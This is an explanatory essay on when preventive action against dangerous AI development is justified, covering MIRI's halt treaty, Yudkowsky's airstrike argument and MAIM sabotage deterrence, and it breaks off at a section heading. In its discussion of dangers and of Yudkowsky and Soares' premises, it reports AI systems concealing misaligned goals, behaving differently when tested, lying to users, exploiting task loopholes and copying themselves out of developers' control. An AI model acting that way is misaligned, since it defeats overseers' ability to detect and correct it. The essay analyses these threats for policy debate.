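# Preemptive action against dangerous AI development: when it is justified despite its own risks

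## What preemptive action means and why AI raises the question

Preemptive action against dangerous AI development is any step to slow, stop or redirect an AI project, or AI development as a whole, before it has caused a catastrophe and before anyone has shown that one is likely. Proposals range from a company pausing its own work to a state bombing another state's data centres. Philosophers, lawyers, strategists and AI researchers disagree about which of these steps are ever justified and who may take them.

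If governments wait until someone has proven a danger from AI, they may be unable to stop it. If they act sooner, they may start a war or hold back useful science for years to avert something that was never going to happen. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded in 1945 by builders of the first atomic bombs, warns in *Converging Risks* (2026) that waiting for definitive evidence may carry risks. It advises policymakers to ask whether the evidence that would settle a question is likely to arrive before the outcome can no longer be changed. Acting on a false alarm is hard to recognise as a mistake even afterwards, because the absence of a catastrophe could also mean that the action prevented one.

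### The technology

Much of the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. The paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

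Compute means the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the current path to more capable AI as amassing specialised chips in massive data centres (CNAS, 2025). Compute matters for intervention because outsiders can see and interrupt it. Anyone can copy code, but a large data centre is a physical site that needs a power supply, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

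An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are better still at AI research, and so on. Suppose the first new generation takes a year and each generation halves the time the next one needs. The second then takes six months, the third takes three, and every later generation arrives within two years of the start. If improvements instead become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, each generation takes about as long as the last and there is no explosion. It is an open question which of these is closer to the truth. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that "We are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable.

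The question matters in late 2026 because AI already does a good deal of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is about two years of earlier progress in one. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, as CNA reported in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. METR also cautioned that the benchmarks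 cover tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blog Bot Mutiny, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), adds that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even the lower estimate is an acceleration, and METR's report followed a summer in which AI agents had hacked outside organisations and some developers had paused part of their work.

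### The dangers

Humans could lose control of AI if developers trained a system whose goals only resembled the intended ones, and the system concealed the difference until nobody could correct it. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop such a system only before it reached superintelligence, which is a large part of the case for acting early. They also report that experts disagree about whether anyone would detect the problem in time. Forty percent of the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence the same year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

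A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state or company could gain one if, for example, its AI learned to locate an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, so that the enemy could no longer threaten nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also questions whether AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a tolerable cost, and might sometimes fail.

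Catastrophic misuse could occur if a terrorist group used an AI system to make a biological weapon that it could not have made without one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard this as a serious problem for any policy that leaves powerful models open to all, because some biological weapons appear much easier to build than to defend against. They also list war between great powers and a permanent authoritarian regime as catastrophes. These two complicate the debate because an attempt to stop AI could also cause either one.

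The intervention a person favours depends heavily on which danger they fear most. Someone who fears a rival's dominance has a reason to build AGI first, while someone who fears loss of control has a reason to stop everybody, including their own side. Others doubt that AI is so dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes people who think today's AI is overhyped, those who see it as a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, and those who think it may lead to autonomous systems beyond human control. Drastic early action makes the most sense to the last group and very little to the first.

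### Preemption and prevention

In ordinary speech, "preemptive" describes any action taken ahead of a harm. Strategists and lawyers reserve the word for action against an attack or harm that is about to happen, and they call action against a more distant danger "preventive". A state acts preemptively if it strikes an army that has massed on its border and is about to invade, and preventively if it bombs a reactor because the reactor might yield a weapon some years from now. The first state can see the troops and has no time to try anything else, whereas the second is relying on a forecast and usually does have time, which is one reason preventive action is much harder to defend under international law.

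By this standard, nearly all proposals for action against AI are preventive, whatever their supporters call them. A training run or a shipment of chips does no immediate harm. Harm follows only if the training succeeds, the resulting system is as capable as its critics fear, and the system then turns on others or its owner uses it against them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the argument for sabotage as a prediction that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence. The *Superpowers and AGI* proposal that Washington rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI is also preventive. Preemption would look more like cutting the power to a system while it is copying itself out of its developer's control.

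The distinction depends on knowing how close a danger is, and with AI this is unusually difficult. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, escapes easy counting. Events at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 suggest that the view from inside a company is not much clearer:

- On 2 November the company told prospective investors that it had in the past failed to notice a large acceleration of its own research in time. It added that it might soon reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatic AI-driven acceleration, though no existing model had done so, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).
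- On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.
- On 10 November an updated filing treated the acceleration threshold as reached, the Romanian site Playtech reported in *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. This was not a claim that AI had begun to improve itself autonomously.

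A government trying to judge a foreign project would have far less information than Anthropic or METR had, so it might well mistake prevention for preemption, or the reverse.

### The interventions

The table lists the main interventions from least to most forceful. Covert sabotage means hidden, deniable interference that degrades a project, whereas a cyberattack means disruption on a scale the victim is bound to notice.

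| Intervention | Who can do it | How reversible it is | What it could set off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own pause | The developer alone | Fully; work can restart at any time | Less careful rivals catch up or pull ahead |
| Regulation | A national government | Largely, though repeal can be slow | Developers move abroad; the state gains power over the technology |
| Export controls | States that make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment | Easy to lift, but the target keeps any chip industry it has built in the meantime | Trade retaliation, smuggling, more tension over Taiwan |
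| A treaty halt | The United States and China at least, and eventually every state with enough compute | By agreement, though the lost years do not come back | Secret projects, disputes over cheating, lasting power for whoever enforces it |
| Covert sabotage | An intelligence service | The target can repair the damage; trust is harder to repair | Discovery and reprisal; projects move to hidden sites |
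| Cyberattack | A state's cyber forces, possibly private groups | The target can often restore its systems; the attacker cannot recall code that has spread | Retaliation in kind, harm to bystanders, escalation to armed force |
| Military strike | A state with long-range forces | The target can rebuild over years; deaths are permanent | War, and possibly nuclear war if both sides have nuclear weapons |

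The first two rows already have concrete versions. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to a 14-day gap between training one model and using it to train the next. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes 60 to 90 days for the most advanced models and wants governments to be able to pause training. At the other extreme, the CNAS analyst Jacob Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war, according to the French site Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. The article says he urges Washington to plan for strikes, but the published summary of his report recommends only an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene.

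A less forceful action can do more harm than a more forceful one. For example, a treaty halt that lasted for decades could do more harm, by preventing cures and growth, than a cyberattack that delayed one project by a month. The rows also overlap, because a halt needs enforcement and the enforcers may threaten sabotage or strikes. Barnett and Scher rate a coordinated halt as low risk for both war and loss of control, and a world of mutual sabotage threats as high risk for war and medium risk for loss of control. These ratings are their own judgements, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt.

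Export controls, and any halt defined by a compute limit, work by restricting chips. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so limits on chips may miss a growing part of what drives progress. They would still affect some of it, since AI systems that do research need chips to run.

### The five positions

Supporters of an early stop want an enforced international halt to the development of AI above a set level of capability or compute, before anyone has proven the danger. Supporters of deterrence favour mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so that the threat of sabotage deters all of them from trying. Those who want to build first think it is safest for a responsible state or company to reach powerful AI before its rivals and use the lead to protect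 everyone else. Others would set tripwires in advance, which are observable signs that trigger a stated response, and take drastic action only when one appears. Advocates of restraint and resilience expect early intervention to do more harm than it prevents, and would instead work to make society better able to withstand AI's effects.

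## The case for stopping AI development before the danger is proven

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for an early stop in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that also employs Barnett and Scher. They think that if governments wait for proof of the danger, they will lose their only chance to survive it. Their argument has four premises:

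1. Superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control. Developers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. A training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can give the system a particular goal by editing those numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts.
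2. Nobody could correct the first failure. If a rocket explodes, engineers can study the wreck and build another, but a superintelligence that had escaped would not allow its makers a second attempt. Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching a space probe in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Engineers can send a probe new software, but they cannot walk over and fix it.
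3. No clear signal need come first. A system that planned to take over would have a reason to behave well until it could win, and the newest models can often tell when someone is testing them. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that harm grows in step with capability. As they put it in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.
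4. Delay narrows the options. Every year there are more chips to track, and governments have more reason to build secret data centres. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, states would also have to stop people from running it, which is harder than stopping them from training it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt the development of more powerful AI now, while they still can.

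The evidence for these premises is uneven. Researchers have documented lying and cheating in current models and measured how quickly training becomes more efficient. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, so any claim about what one would do is an extrapolation. Yudkowsky and Soares are still close to certain that building one with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause extinction. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants to avoid far smaller and less likely disasters. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, though most saw a smaller chance.

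### The *Time* article and the use of force

The argument first reached a wide public in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In a *Time* magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) replied that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap as algorithms improved.

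Much of the criticism was about one sentence, in which Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. The article came up at a White House press briefing, and some readers took it as a call for violence.

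Yudkowsky answers them in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He says he meant the kind of force that stands behind any law, which people can predict and avoid, as they do when they pay their taxes. He wants states to announce the ban and its enforcement plainly because he thinks many wars began when one government misjudged what another would fight over. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would have the United States and China threaten to destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He would want them to carry out the threat even though North Korea might respond with nuclear weapons, which he thinks unlikely. He opposes any first use of nuclear weapons by the enforcers. He also opposes private violence, partly because if an attack ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips and carry on.

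However, force can be predictable without being lawful. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that no treaty he knew of allows force against a state that never signed it, except in defence of a member under attack. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. The reader thought Israel had been right to attack but pointed out that the strike was illegal. The comparison with taxes has the same weakness, because a taxpayer lives under the government that taxes him, whereas North Korea would not be bound by a treaty between other countries. Yudkowsky has a good answer to the charge that he encourages vigilantes, but he has not shown that the strikes he proposes would be anything other than preventive war.

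### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty for such a halt. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty would start as an agreement between those two countries, and others would join later. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council would govern it by unanimous decision, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body under the Council would track chips, monitor training and update the limits.

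The main limits apply to training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are the single calculations that a computer performs.

| Training | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data; inspectors approve the run, watch it and can pause it |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
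| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. Yudkowsky and Soares call many of the numbers guesses in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version they published on their book's website.

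Inspectors could enforce the limits only if they knew where the chips were. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move the hardware to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. New chips are fairly easy to follow, because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Police and intelligence agencies would look for older chips using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues defend this search against some critics who think it pointless because newly made chips will soon far outnumber the old ones. They reply that a secret project needs only a certain number of unmonitored chips, however small a share of the world's stock that is.

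Limits on chips would not work for long by themselves. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes ten times the permitted compute today would fit under the limit in a little over two years. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and into more capable general AI, while allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could check compliance by interviewing researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Enforcing the research ban looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large data centre or anything else visible by satellite.

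The draft allows members to put increasing pressure on a state that refuses to join. They would first deny it chips and chipmaking equipment, and could then impose sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, and other measures had failed or there was no time for them, they could attack the facilities with cyber or military operations. MIRI would require the attackers to minimise harm to others, explain their reasons in public and stop once the project stopped. The Executive Council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. A member would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

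These rules seem much more likely to work against a small country than against the United States or China. Since the Council decides unanimously, either of them could apparently veto a finding against itself. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to catch the other cheating, and if it did, it could leave the agreement or attack a nuclear power. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by one of the draft's authors, argues more optimistically that no government should want to cheat, because a superintelligence that escaped control would kill its owner along with everyone else, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage. But this only applies to governments that already believe superintelligence is that dangerous. A government that did not believe it might well see the treaty as a way for its rivals to hold it back.

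Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and advance notice of major training runs. They want the full halt to be able to last decades. It would end once researchers had spent years reliably solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence.

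### Milder calls for a stop

Many people who want to stop superintelligence have not endorsed anything so detailed. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement has no compute limits and no provision for force, so a signatory could still object to airstrikes or to a ban on research. The AI researcher Connor Leahy took a similar position before a Canadian parliamentary committee, asking governments to prevent superintelligence first and then work out sensible rules for less dangerous AI (parliamentary record, openparliament.ca).

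In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI proposes to pause work on general models that have more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), use more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or would probably be more capable than GPT-4. The compute limit is ten times higher than MIRI's. The capability limit is now much stricter than the compute limit, because models much smaller than GPT-4 have overtaken it since OpenAI released it in 2023. PauseAI would allow some training runs if their developers could show that the runs were safe. Its position on enforcement is not much milder than MIRI's. It thinks economic sanctions may be enough, but that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases.

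PauseAI accepts that a pause could come too early and cost the world some of the benefits of AI. It gives several reasons for pausing now regardless:

- It believes the chance of a catastrophe soon is already high enough.
- A treaty could take years to negotiate, so a campaign that waits for the right moment will miss it.
- The longer governments wait, the more money companies will have invested in AI and the harder they will lobby against a pause.
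- The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that someone who faces an uncertain deadline should do whatever would be best if the deadline were the earliest possible one.

Russell's rule is sensible when preparing early has few downsides, as with packing the night before a flight that might leave at dawn. But a long pause has large downsides, which the rule doesn't account for. The point about treaties is stronger, but it supports starting negotiations now more than stopping development now.

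One worry about a pause is that it might never end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped draw attention to the dangers of AI, has warned that society could eventually become too afraid of AI to use it. PauseAI's answer is to set the conditions for resuming in advance, but it gives two different conditions. In one place it would let development resume once there was broad agreement that developers knew how to build advanced AI safely, and in another only once they could build AI that was provably safe. Nobody knows how to prove that today's systems are safe, so the second condition could keep the pause in place for a very long time.

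### What the critics deny

The argument depends most on the premise that nobody could correct the first failure. If people could, they could shut down the first system that escaped, find out what went wrong and try again, much as the aviation industry does after a plane crash. That accident would also be the clear warning that Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect, and a government that had waited for it would have lost little. But if the failure is permanent, even a modest chance of it is a strong reason to act early.

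Critics doubt that there will be a single, decisive first attempt. They usually object that developers can experiment on weaker systems and learn from those failures, according to a Yudkowsky supporter's comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. A commenter on *The Problem*, a MIRI essay, argues that how long AI stays near the human level matters a great deal. He thinks an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if researchers had three years to work with such systems before superintelligence arrived. The systems themselves might help with alignment research, and Anthropic has a team that hopes to use AI to do it.

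Scher and colleagues reply that AI systems may already be dangerous by the time they are strong enough to solve the problem. They argue that relying on AI to solve it would be reckless, though they do not claim that the approach must fail. Yudkowsky expects some methods that work on weaker systems to stop working on much stronger ones, in ways nobody can discover beforehand.

The events of 2026 do not settle this. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that humanity had met earlier warning signs with "a collective shrug". The pauses after the hacking incidents of summer 2026 were a stronger response, and they show that people can survive some failures and respond to them. But the AI agents involved were far from superintelligent, and fixing their faults may teach researchers little about controlling something much cleverer than themselves. How much researchers can learn also depends on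 how much time they have, and the acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests they may have less than the critics hope.

Other critics think the danger is too unlikely to justify a halt. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter put the risk of ruin at about 1%. He feared that strict controls would delay treatments for ageing and so cause between 100 million and a billion avoidable deaths. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, which would justify decades of safety research. On these figures, a halt would cause more deaths than it prevented, unless one also counts the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

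Yudkowsky rejects the charge that only a tyranny could enforce a halt. He points out that some people said the same in the 1940s and 1950s about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that states slowed it without a world dictatorship. He thinks most people would hardly notice a law against spending billions of dollars on an illegal data centre. MIRI's draft would affect more people, since it covers $500,000 worth of chips and restricts what some scientists may study. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they expect a worse concentration of power without a halt, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence.

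Even someone who accepts all four premises could doubt that a halt would make people safer. Nora Belrose, a critic whom PauseAI quotes, warns that chips would keep improving during a pause. If chip performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, developers would get 16 times as much computing power for the same money after ten years, and AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended. PauseAI would also pause the relevant chip research, and MIRI's draft restricts it. A supporter of a moratorium, replying to the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, agrees that it would be dangerous to stop temporarily and then lift every limit at once, but says that nobody is proposing this. The limits could still end all at once if the treaty collapsed. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement might fail, and that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose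 between keeping to the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

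## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

MIRI would use force to back up a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger it, and because each government would suspect the others of carrying on in secret. They also oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence first, because rivals could watch it by satellite and would act before it finished.

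Suppose a state learns that a rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may soon have weapons that nobody else can counter. If it loses control, the system endangers every country. Either way, the state has a reason to stop the project. Promises would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that an American assurance of peaceful use would reassure Russia. Adam Khoja also works at the Center for AI Safety, and the September 2025 essay responds to critics of the original paper.

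Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, which a state would climb if the milder steps failed:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical strikes on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

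They expect a government that foresees all this to give up its bid for dominance. They call this regime mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A government could try to protect its project by building underground, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies could also still get into an underground site.

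Sabotage could also start a war by accident, so the paper proposes precautions. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond at each stage, so that nobody mistook an attack on a training run for the start of a general war. They would build large data centres far from cities and improve their cyberweapons so that they relied less on bombs. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, which are harder to deter. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, though this was still speculative when the paper was published.

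Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to guard their models closely against thieves and terrorists. This is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which works best if a rival's spies can get in. Delaney concludes that someone who wants MAIM to succeed should not want the leading country to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

### Prediction and recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and they recommend that states turn this into an organised and stable system. A reader can accept the prediction but reject the recommendation.

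Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, assuming that the United States is ahead and China wants to stop it. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China expected that, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If China attacked this way, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. His figures also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one analyst's guesses, but Delaney takes MAIM seriously and still thinks it more likely to fail than to work.

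Whether MAIM would be good is a separate question. Delaney thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help researchers solve alignment, and how much better or worse a future shared by the United States and China would be than one dominated by the United States.

Philip Root (2026), writing for the American research organisation RAND, offers some support for the prediction. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the race as a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Root found that both countries would choose sabotage even though cooperation would give them the most economic growth. But the countries in this model carry out the sabotage, whereas if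 deterrence worked, the threat would usually be enough.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. The two forms of deterrence work differently at nearly every step.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
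| Evidence of the act | Incoming missiles or explosions | Intelligence reports, satellite images, inspections |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Effect of the response | Destroys the attacker's society | Disables the project, at least for a time |
| What the threatening state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | Early warning and a quick way to disable the project |
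| How long it must last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

Timing is the main difficulty. A state with nuclear submarines can wait to see whether a suspected attack is real, because it can retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, if a state waits for certainty, its rival may already have won. A state therefore needs a visible red line, meaning a development it has declared unacceptable, and a threat that works in time.

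Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a different kind of deterrence and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison makes it prevention in the strict sense whenever the rival's project is still some way from success. They think critics are wrong to ask whether a victim could retaliate reliably or identify its attacker, because a government may hesitate to start a project that somebody is likely to sabotage, even if it would never learn who did it.

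David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for any kind of deterrence. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the red line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and explain where it is. That state also needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The penalty must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must care about costs and benefits. Abecassis thinks that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the strategic problem correctly, but that MAIM fails several conditions.

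### Can a state see the danger coming?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) thinks governments could easily misjudge a rival's progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, he imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling chips and attacks, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. In another example, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones. Its developers attributed this partly to better algorithms, which a count of chips would not reveal.

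Arnold adds that research spread over many laboratories is hard to monitor and that a breakthrough might come too fast for anyone to respond. Spying on a project can also look like stealing from it, and sometimes spies do steal. If each government feared that the other was about to attack, each might attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would misjudge each other even without MAIM, and that inspections would at least reduce the errors. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem. However, a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects has less freedom to wait when the evidence is unclear, so under MAIM a misreading may be more likely to end in an attack. Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, also finds the plan for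 inspections circular, because states are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage but cannot tie that threat to a red line they cannot monitor without inspections.

### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at recursive self-improvement by a large population of AI systems, which they call an intelligence recursion. The original paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

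Abecassis argues in the MIRI essay that this line comes too late, because once AI systems can do all the research, there may be very little time left to stop them. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a confrontation. Developers cannot easily avoid the line while improving their models in other ways, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Anthropic's partly automated research supports his point about small steps, since a foreign government would struggle to identify the day such a company crossed the line.

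Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They concede that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but expect governments to clarify their positions through talks and, if talks fail, through small acts of sabotage.

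One weakness of the comparison with cyberattacks is that an intelligence recursion could begin inside a company with few outward signs. Everybody would notice if a cyberattack took down the American power grid, even though nobody knows how much damage would bring a nuclear response.

Abecassis would rather set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, which other states could see more easily. But this would delay some of the benefits of AI and turn MAIM into something close to the halt that MIRI wants. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could eventually support earlier red lines.

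### Would sabotage work?

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training. Abecassis argues in the MIRI essay that they could recover from tampering by going back to an earlier saved version, losing only some of their progress. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going at a slower pace.

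Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise a more basic difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it abandons it or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. Suppose that a project costs *C*, that success would be worth *V*, and that sabotage stops the project with probability *p*. If losing the project is the only penalty, the expected gain from trying is (1 − *p*)*V* − *C*. If the project costs $100 billion and success is worth $1 trillion, trying pays unless sabotage works at least 90% of the time. A government that hoped to dominate the world would presumably value success at more than $1 trillion, so sabotage would have to be even more reliable to deter it.

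The threatening state could raise the penalty by promising to attack targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, whereas deterrence by denial only makes the attempt likely to fail. Abecassis expects that MAIM would be effective only with punishment, which would make escalation much more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose safer methods if other states aimed their threats at the most dangerous ones. If it refused all talks, everyone would know its intentions. They also think that today's data centres and chip supply chains are too fragile for any country to protect soon. These would be real benefits, but they consist of delay and better information. If the rival keeps going, deterrence has failed, and the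 other states still have to decide whether to escalate.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

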